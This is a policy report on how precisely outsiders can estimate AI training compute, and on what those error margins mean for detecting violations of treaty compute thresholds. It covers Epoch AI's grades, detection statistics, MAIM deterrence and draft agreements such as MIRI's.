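# Whether open-source estimates of AI compute are precise enough for treaty thresholds

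## How outsiders estimate AI compute, and how wrong they expect to be

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several proposed international agreements would ban training above a set amount of compute or require a license for it. The rationale is that more compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Most developers of the largest models keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from public evidence such as papers, company accounts, permits, trade data and commercial satellite images. This is called open-source monitoring, a term unrelated to open-source software.

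People who publish outside estimates of AI training compute also publish how wrong they expect to be. For most of the models an agreement would cover, they allow for errors much larger than a factor of two. So if an agreement set the limit at 10^26 operations and a careful outsider estimated a developer's latest training run at 2 × 10^26, that estimate usually would not be enough to show that the developer had broken the limit.

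### Units

These operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP/s, which is operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. One chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers train on many thousands of chips at once.

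Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. According to *AI scaling*, a running collection of findings from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. Counting the chips alone would have understated their capacity by a factor of 2.5.

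A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute, speed or chips above which an agreement or law forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. Heim and Koessler describe a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a separate threshold for computing clusters, in operations per second.

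### Three ways to estimate a training run

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

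Another method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six comes about as follows. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much again, so four more. (If the developer runs through the same data several times, every pass counts.)

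Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, is one of the few large models whose training compute outsiders can estimate from both chip time and operation count, and Epoch AI's *Records* gives both estimates. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour, 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40% gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which give an operation count of 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%. If the operation count is right, the true utilisation was about 43%, slightly above the assumed 40%.

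Utilisation is the input that outsiders most often lack. Epoch AI has a figure for it, in the form it prefers, for only 63 of the 3,731 models in its database. This gap alone causes a fairly small error, since someone who guesses 40% when the truth is 30% or 50% is wrong by a third at most. Errors can be larger when outsiders don't know the number of chips, which is on record for 860 models, or the training time, which is on record for 558. Epoch AI notes that some developers disclose only that training took "months" or that the data ran to "trillions" of items. "Months" could mean two or six, which is a threefold range, and uncertainty about the number of chips widens it further.

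Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the operation-counting formula should count only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. An outsider who knew only the total would overstate the training compute more than tenfold.

Even people who know everything about a run can disagree about how much compute it used, because, as Heim and Koessler point out, there is no standard method for measuring training compute. The EU's law counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. (They were writing in 2024, and developers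 have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run.) They don't think the exact method is critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for the threshold they propose, which is a first filter that triggers notification and closer scrutiny. At fourfold growth, a threefold difference in measured compute amounts to less than ten months of growth. The method matters more for a prohibition, which depends on whether a particular developer exceeded a specific number.

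When a developer publishes neither the hardware nor the size of a model, outsiders can still estimate its compute from its test scores. For each benchmark (a standard test), Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model being tested, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. To check this method, Epoch AI held out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

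That is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run. Still, five of the seven estimates in Epoch AI's comparison were too high, and two of them wrongly put models over the EU's legal threshold. The benchmark method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 to train, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24.

The test also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because it could only include models whose compute was known, while the method is meant for models whose compute is unknown. Developers learn to get the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. For this reason Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also declined to use it on "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute while answering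 and so score higher than their training alone would suggest. Nearly every leading model now works like o1. An Anthropic co-founder gave some support to the worry about overestimates in December 2026, saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

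Epoch AI grades the records in its database and defines the three main grades as 90% intervals. The width of each interval can be expressed as an error factor. Multiplying an estimate by this factor gives the upper end of the interval, and dividing by it gives the lower end. The grades give the following intervals for the run at 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Grade | Error factor | 90% interval around 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Typical evidence |
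|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 6.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | The developer's own figure, or a calculation that lacks only utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 | A calculation with some further ambiguity |
| Speculative | 31 | 6.5 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^27 | Plausible ranges for chips and training time, benchmark scores, leaks |

The limit of 10^26 lies inside all three intervals. Even at the Confident grade, a run estimated at double the limit could have used two thirds of what the agreement allows. The whole interval is above the limit only if the estimate exceeds 3 × 10^26 at the Confident grade, 10^27 at Likely, or 3.1 × 10^27 at Speculative.

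A model's grade depends on how many assumptions the estimator has to make and how much each one could change the estimate. An estimate stays at Confident if the estimator has to guess utilisation within the usual range. MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded Likely because its developers reported a week of training on one Nvidia V100 chip, but not the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI reckons that these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. An estimate is Speculative when it rests almost entirely on credible ranges for things that nobody has reported.

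Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. OpenAI released the model in 2023, and it was the most capable in the world for about a year. Epoch AI used secondhand reports to roughly gauge the hardware and the length of the training run. However, a table it published in August 2026 puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and grades the estimate Likely. The evidence may have improved, or the guide may be out of date. Either way, the estimate was still not graded Confident after three years of outside attention to the most discussed model of its time.

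### Where the frontier models fall

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Its compute estimates were high-precision for 9 of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. The nine models with high-precision estimates came from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Inflection, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight of the ten speculative entries, Epoch gave no number. It argued only that the model must have passed the threshold, usually because it outperformed some other model and its developer had plenty of chips. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not confidently rule them out.

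Some of the low-precision figures are based on very little evidence. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

Estimates have since become less certain and less complete. The August 2026 table from Epoch AI has figures of at least 10^25 FLOP for six models released since the start of 2025. Epoch grades the figures for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Likely and those for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as Speculative, and it grades none as Confident. The table gives no compute figures for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released in 2026.

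Many of those models still have a grade, so a hurried reader could miss this. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is graded "Confident" but has no compute figure. Epoch AI explains that a grade describes the most uncertain of three entries (training compute, parameters and training data size) and skips any that are blank. When the compute field is blank, the grade therefore carries no information about compute.

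The only 2026 models with compute figures in the table are Chinese models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all below 10^25 FLOP. So the public evidence is best for models that an agreement with a limit of 10^26 would not restrict. Even these models are hard to classify under the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below that threshold, but the estimate could be off by a factor of ten.

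A factor of three is therefore the best margin Epoch AI offers, and it is not typical of frontier models whose developers disclose little. For those models, the realistic options are a factor of ten, a factor of thirty or no estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the limit in the opening example. It rates that estimate Speculative, which gives a 90% interval from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28. Its estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are also above 10^26, but their intervals extend well below it too, so Epoch AI cannot be certain that any of the three runs passed 10^26.

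Revisions also indicate how imprecise the estimates are. Epoch AI's 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its later table put it at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times higher. The change is within Epoch AI's tolerance for a "Likely" estimate, but a monitor using these estimates to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have first cleared OpenAI and a year later accused it of a violation over the same model.

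Agreements that cap chips require a different kind of estimate. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from chip designers' shipments and revenue, and from the supply of components such as advanced wafers and memory, rather than from the models trained on the chips. Errors in utilisation or training time therefore do not affect this estimate, but it has other errors. Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show what the company had trained on them.

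## How an error margin becomes missed violations and false alarms

Suppose again that the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a monitor (whoever checks compliance) estimates a training run at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The monitor can accuse the developer or let the run pass, and either choice may be a mistake. How often each mistake happens depends on the estimate's error factor and on the alarm line, which is the estimated value at which the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm line can be higher than the legal limit, and usually should be.

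The calculation below gives the rate of each mistake. It is original to this report and applies textbook statistics to the 90% intervals that Epoch AI attaches to its estimates. Until the discussion of bias, it makes the simplifying assumption that outsiders are as likely to guess too low as too high.

### From an error factor to an alarm line

Errors in a compute estimate multiply. If an outsider assumes twice the true number of chips and 1.5 times the true training time, the estimate is three times too high. On a logarithmic scale, these errors add instead, and an estimate three times too high is as far from the truth as one three times too low. The sum of many separate errors tends to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so we assume that the logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true value.

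Call the error factor F and the standard deviation of this distribution σ. In any normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, with 5% above that range and 5% below it. By the definition of F, 90% of estimates lie between the truth divided by F and the truth multiplied by F. Therefore

log F = 1.645 × σ

Suppose the monitor will tolerate a 5% chance of accusing a developer whose run is exactly at the limit. Because 5% of estimates for that run will be above F times the limit, the monitor should set its alarm line there. With an error factor of 3 and a limit of 10^26, it raises an alarm only when an estimate exceeds 3 × 10^26.

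Next, take a developer that breaks the limit. If its run is F times the limit, the estimates centre on the alarm line itself and half of them fall above it, so the monitor catches the violation half the time. To catch a violation 95% of the time, the monitor needs 95% of the estimates to clear the line, which means that the true value must be F times higher than the line. The line is already F times the limit, so the violation must be F × F times the limit. For a run of V times the limit in general,

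detection probability = Φ(1.645 × (log V / log F − 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. Setting the detection probability to 90% gives V = F^1.78.

| Error factor (F) | Violation caught 50% of the time | Caught 90% of the time | Caught 95% of the time | Chance of catching a run at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
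| 1.3 | 1.3× the limit | 1.6× | 1.7× | over 99% |
| 2 | 2× | 3.4× | 4× | 50% |
| 3 | 3× | 7.1× | 9× | 27% |
| 10 | 10× | 60× | 100× | 13% |
| 31 | 31× | 450× | 961× | 9% |

The rows for 3, 10 and 31 correspond to Epoch AI's three confidence grades. Estimates as precise as those in the rows for 1.3 and 2 would require better information about a frontier model than outsiders usually have.

The error factor is squared because it enters twice. The monitor raises the alarm line above the limit to protect compliant developers, and a violator's estimate may come out too low. An error factor of 3 therefore becomes a factor of 9. With an error factor of 10 and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a run must reach 10^28 FLOP to face a 95% chance of detection, which is about twenty times the highest figure that Epoch AI has published for any training run.

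These multiples can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, puts the growth trend for the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a ninefold violation equals about 17 months of growth and a hundredfold violation equals three years. A monitor with an error factor of 10 could therefore miss a developer that ignored the agreement and kept growing its training runs at this rate for a year or two.

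Smaller violations are even harder to detect. For a run at twice the limit and an error factor of 3, log 2 / log 3 is 0.63, so the chance of detection is Φ(1.645 × −0.37) = Φ(−0.61), or 27%.

### Moving the alarm line

A monitor that finds this too lenient can lower the alarm line, even as far as the legal limit. With the line at the limit, it catches a threefold violation 95% of the time, but it also accuses half of the developers whose runs are exactly at the limit, because half of their estimates come out too high. The table shows the effects of three alarm lines when the error factor is 3.

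| Alarm line | Chance of accusing a developer at half the limit | Developer at the limit | Chance of catching a run at 2× the limit | Run at 3× | Run at 9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2× the limit | 2% | 15% | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 3× the limit | 0.4% | 5% | 27% | 50% | 95% |

Every move that spares compliant developers also spares violators. Only a smaller error factor improves both at once.

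Developers can reduce their risk of a false accusation by staying well under the limit. If the alarm line is set at the limit, the risk falls from 50% for a developer exactly at the limit to 15% for one using half the permitted compute. But developers may object during negotiations to giving up half their permitted compute because someone else's estimates are poor.

Governments could also set the legal limit far below the level of compute that worries them, so that any dangerous run would be a large violation. With an error factor of 3, a limit at one ninth of the dangerous level gives a 95% chance of catching a run that reaches that level. The limit has to fall quickly as the estimates get worse. If the dangerous level were 10^26 FLOP and the error factor 31, the limit would have to be about 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had probably already passed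 that. An outright ban at 10^23 FLOP would prohibit a great deal of ordinary work to prevent a few large runs.

A low threshold is easier to defend when crossing it only triggers reporting. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower their training-compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic argues that 10^26 misses some capable models, a concern unrelated to measurement error, but the change would also help with detection. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be ten times over the new threshold. An outside monitor with an error factor of 3 would have a 96% chance of noticing that the developer should have reported the run, and one with an error factor of 10 would have a 50% chance.

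### How many runs crowd a threshold

A 5% false-alarm rate applies separately to each run at the limit, so false alarms add up when a monitor assesses many runs. Suppose the monitor assesses 30 runs with an error factor of 3 and an alarm line at three times the limit. Of these runs, 29 are exactly at the limit and one is at three times the limit. On average, the monitor will raise 29 × 5% = 1.45 false alarms and 0.5 correct ones, because it catches a threefold violation half the time. About a quarter of the alarms (0.5 out of 1.95) are therefore correct. If the errors are independent, there is a 77% chance that the monitor accuses at least one compliant developer.

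Setting the alarm line at the limit would catch the violator 95% of the time, but it would also produce 14.5 false alarms on average, so about one alarm in sixteen would be correct. To keep the chance of making even one false accusation to 5% or less, the monitor would have to set the line at about seven times the limit, and its chance of catching the threefold violation would fall to 10%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all 29 compliant runs are exactly at the limit. If they were at half the limit, the monitor would raise only 0.1 false alarms on average, and more than four fifths of its alarms would be correct. So it helps to know how many runs are close to the thresholds that governments have used or proposed.

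Many models are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above it and gave compute figures for 25 of them, and 14 of those figures were no higher than 3 × 10^25. A monitor with an error factor of 3 and the alarm line described above would have raised no alarm over any of those 14 models, even though Epoch AI's best guess was that each had reached the threshold. Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 other models had reached it too. Some of these had an interval that overlapped the threshold, while others had no compute estimate but ranked high on a leaderboard and came from a developer with enough hardware.

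At 10^26 the public evidence consists mostly of forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It made these projections by extrapolating the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers keep up with the leader. The results depend heavily on investment and on how many developers compete:

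| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures count each new training run once, so all versions of GPT-4o count as one model, and DeepSeek-R1 does not count separately from DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it on. An agreement that counted variants would have more models to assess. The forecast also covers only models that become public, although Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period generally do.

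Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the forecast for the start of 2027 is coming true, because most of the leading models of 2026 have no public compute figure. The forecast may have been too high, since IT之家 reported that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP.

The forecast also assumes there is no limit. If an agreement capped training at 10^26, developers that would otherwise have exceeded the cap would have a strong incentive to stop just short of it. Runs that might have been spread between 10^26 and 10^27 would cluster just below the cap, where estimates are least reliable for distinguishing compliant runs from violations. The example therefore puts 29 runs exactly at the limit. This assumption is pessimistic, but a cap does push developers towards the limit. At the same 5% rate, 200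 runs at the limit would produce ten false alarms on average.

### Averaging helps only with independent errors

Averaging several estimates of the same run can shrink the error factor. If their errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of n estimates divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, and the error factor falls from F to F^(1/√n). Four such estimates, each with an error factor of 10, are together as precise as one with an error factor of 3.2. The smallest violation that the monitor can catch 95% of the time then falls from a hundred times the limit to ten times. Further reductions take many more estimates, and getting from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 would take about eleven independent ones.

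Independent estimates are hard to get, though. If four analysts start from the same leaked chip count, averaging their results does not reduce any error in that count. Estimates from different kinds of evidence, such as a data centre's power supply and a company's chip purchases, are more likely to be independent. The same problem arises when one developer breaks the limit several times. Three runs at twice the limit would give a 61% chance of at least one alarm if the monitor's errors were independent, but a monitor that underestimates a company's data centre once will probably underestimate it again.

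An error that pushes many estimates in the same direction is a bias, and the usual methods can easily introduce one. Epoch AI illustrates its hardware method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chips. OpenAI did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which seemed likely for a large company in 2020, and a utilisation of 30%. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Both assumptions are reasonable, so another careful analyst would probably make them too. If one of them is wrong, both analysts' estimates will be off in the same direction, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the result.

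Anthropic's disclosure prompted Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, to look for errors of this kind in his own guess that Anthropic initially trained the Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he suggested lower values for several of his assumptions at once. Anthropic may have trained in a 16-bit format, at which chips are slower, rather than the 8-bit format he had assumed. Its chips may have run at about 40% utilisation rather than 60% to 70%, in which case a smaller model would fit what he believed about Anthropic's profit margins. The company may also have used 60 training tokens per active parameter instead of 120.

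With the operation-counting formula, Nesov's earlier guess of 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. His revised guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10^25. The estimate drops by a factor of four, from well above a limit of 10^26 to below it, though neither input changes by more than a factor of two. The revised figures are also guesses, but any analyst who had used the earlier ones would have made the same overestimate.

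Averaging estimates can make a shared bias more harmful, because it makes the monitor overconfident. Suppose all outsiders overestimate by a factor of 2, on top of a random error factor of 3. A monitor with one estimate and an alarm line at three times the limit will accuse a developer exactly at the limit 27% of the time, though it believes the rate is 5%. If it averages four estimates, concludes that its error factor has fallen to 1.7, and lowers the alarm line to 1.7 times the limit, it will accuse the same developer 67% of the time.

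In practice some of the error is random and some of it is shared. If a fraction s of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is common to all the estimates, the error factor of an average of n estimates is

F^√(s + (1 − s)/n)

If each estimate has an error factor of 10 and the estimates share half of their error variance, combining four of them reduces the factor to 6.2. Adding more cannot reduce it below 5.1.

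A monitor that knew the size of a bias could divide it out, but to measure the bias it needs training runs whose true compute it can check. Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method lists seven comparisons with such runs, and the estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.4 (geometric mean). Seven cases are too few to tell a bias of that size from chance. A correction fitted to them could also leave much of the bias in place for the companies of most concern under an agreement, since developers that keep their compute secret may train more efficiently than those that publish it.

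### The cost of each mistake

In the example with 30 runs, an alarm has about a 26% chance of being correct. Whether the monitor should act on it depends on the action. Acting makes sense when the probability of a violation, multiplied by the harm of ignoring one, exceeds the probability that the developer is innocent, multiplied by the harm of treating an innocent developer as guilty. At 26%, acting makes sense only if ignoring a violation would do at least 2.9 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

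That condition is easy to meet if the action is a confidential request to see the training records, because an innocent developer loses only some time and perhaps some secrecy. It is much harder to meet if the action is a public accusation or a trade sanction, and some people have proposed much harsher actions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a system of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage, which could include cyberattacks and missile strikes. This requires no treaty, but each state must be able to judge how far its rivals have progressed, so errors in its estimates matter at least as much as they would under a treaty.

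The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot judge this well enough. His AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of each mistake. In the false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, but China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials order sabotage, and China retaliates. In the false negative, American intelligence agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture. China is then the first to reach superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) and soon becomes a power nobody can match.

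When a missed violation could do that much harm, a state has reason to lower its alarm line, perhaps to the limit or below it. With an error factor of 3, moving the line from three times the limit down to the limit raises the chance of a false alarm against a rival at the limit from 5% to 50%. The rival can work this out too, and Arnold describes the spiral that could follow, in which each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence and so has a motive to strike first. The simple comparison of harms above leaves this out because it treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, when between two armed states part of that harm comes from what the other side does because it fears a false alarm.

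Supporters of MAIM can answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses the idea. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja restate the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage. If they are right, states will act on poor estimates anyway, so the useful question is how to improve them. Arnold doesn't reject MAIM outright. He wants states to track more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

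In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development, objects that the MAIM proposal suffers from "unclear and unmonitorable red lines". A limit of 10^26 FLOP would provide a clear red line, but whether anyone could monitor it depends on the error factor. At a factor of 10 or 31, outsiders could detect only enormous violations.

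Some of Arnold's worries would remain even if the estimates were perfect. States have a motive to spread false information that understates their progress, which would bias their rivals' estimates downwards and could distort several sources at once. Better measurement might eventually expose that. But he also points out that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose performance at comparatively low cost surprised American policymakers in January 2025. In his stockpile example, the United States could have counted China's chips correctly and still been wrong about what they were for.

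## Draft agreements and the precision each would need

An error of a factor of 10 in compute estimates would make some agreements unworkable but matter little to others, depending on where they set their limits and how much their inspectors can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which specify compute thresholds.

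*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is the strictest of the four proposals. It is a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would halt training above some limit. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is the plan of the campaign group ControlAI. It follows Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide ban above an agreed amount of compute. The fourth proposal is *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre of the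 nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires reporting, monitoring or a licence above | Limits on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of models that predate the treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure of their own | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
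| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No AI system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting above 10^18 |

Koopmanschap and Barten's summary lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for the Pause Button. The proposal itself, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, only mentions 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, above which a run would attract closer scrutiny. The summary also puts Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s in the same row as Miotti's 10^19, although Aguirre's cap limits how fast a finished AI system runs. A data centre with 200,000 H100s would comply with it as long as no single system used more than half of them.

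### Limits in chips and days

Outside observers see buildings, chip sales and power supplies, so they need to know what a limit in FLOP means in hardware. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula for training compute rearranges to

days = training compute ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For example, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s between them and need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. One H100 therefore does about 10^21 FLOP a month, and the other limits follow from that.

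| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 5 years | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 50 years | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 500 years | 10 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 5,000 years | 8 years |

Limits on speed are easier to convert into chip counts because they refer to peak speed, so utilisation doesn't affect the conversion. Caps of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and the lower tiers of 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s equal about 100 and 1,000.

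Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, with 16 H100s reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, so the chips run 2.5 times as fast as in the formula above. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to 8-bit uses up the allowance faster. Someone who knew exactly how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, could therefore still misjudge the total by a factor of 2.5.

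The last column shows a worse problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in three days, and an outside observer can't tell three days of training from any other use of the chips. To check a limit this low, the observer has to know what the chips were doing.

### A ban well below the frontier

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

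The lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of older models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights (trained parameters). A treaty could not take those weights back, but it could limit how much people improve them. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, and it lets inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only methods on an approved list.

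On this reasoning, a small breach of the ban would not be very dangerous. A run at three times the limit, using 2025 methods, would produce a model like DeepSeek-V3. A run at a hundred times the limit would be more dangerous, since some of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If the aim were only to catch runs of that size, an error factor of 10 would be enough, because it gives a 95% chance of catching them.

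However, that calculation assumes that outsiders know about the run. They normally start from a released model, and a developer who broke the treaty would keep the run secret. Outsiders would then have to detect the hardware, and 1,000 H100s are easy to miss. MIRI accepts that 100,000 chips and a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 FLOP run, but says it gave this consideration little weight.

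A false accusation would also do a lot of damage under this treaty. The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt the project by other means. To avoid a false accusation, a monitor working from outside estimates would want to raise the alarm only when its estimate was well above the limit, and would then miss smaller violations.

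The draft therefore gives outside estimates a minor role. It lists open-source intelligence as one of many ways to locate chips, alongside state intelligence, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

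Inspectors would then check how the chips were used, with cameras and with measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, from 2026, explains that traffic measurements help because large-scale training needs fast connections between chips, so slow cables would limit it. If inspectors could not establish what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. With this much access, inspectors could add up a declared run's operations from its code and logs, which would remove most of the uncertainty found in outside estimates.

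The limit of 16 H100s is meant to cover chips that inspectors never see. A cluster of that size would take two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on whose assumptions one uses. Twice as many chips would still take at least a year, but 160 could do it in two and a half to six months. Estimating an undeclared cluster's size to within a factor of 3 would therefore be enough. Finding the cluster is the harder problem, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

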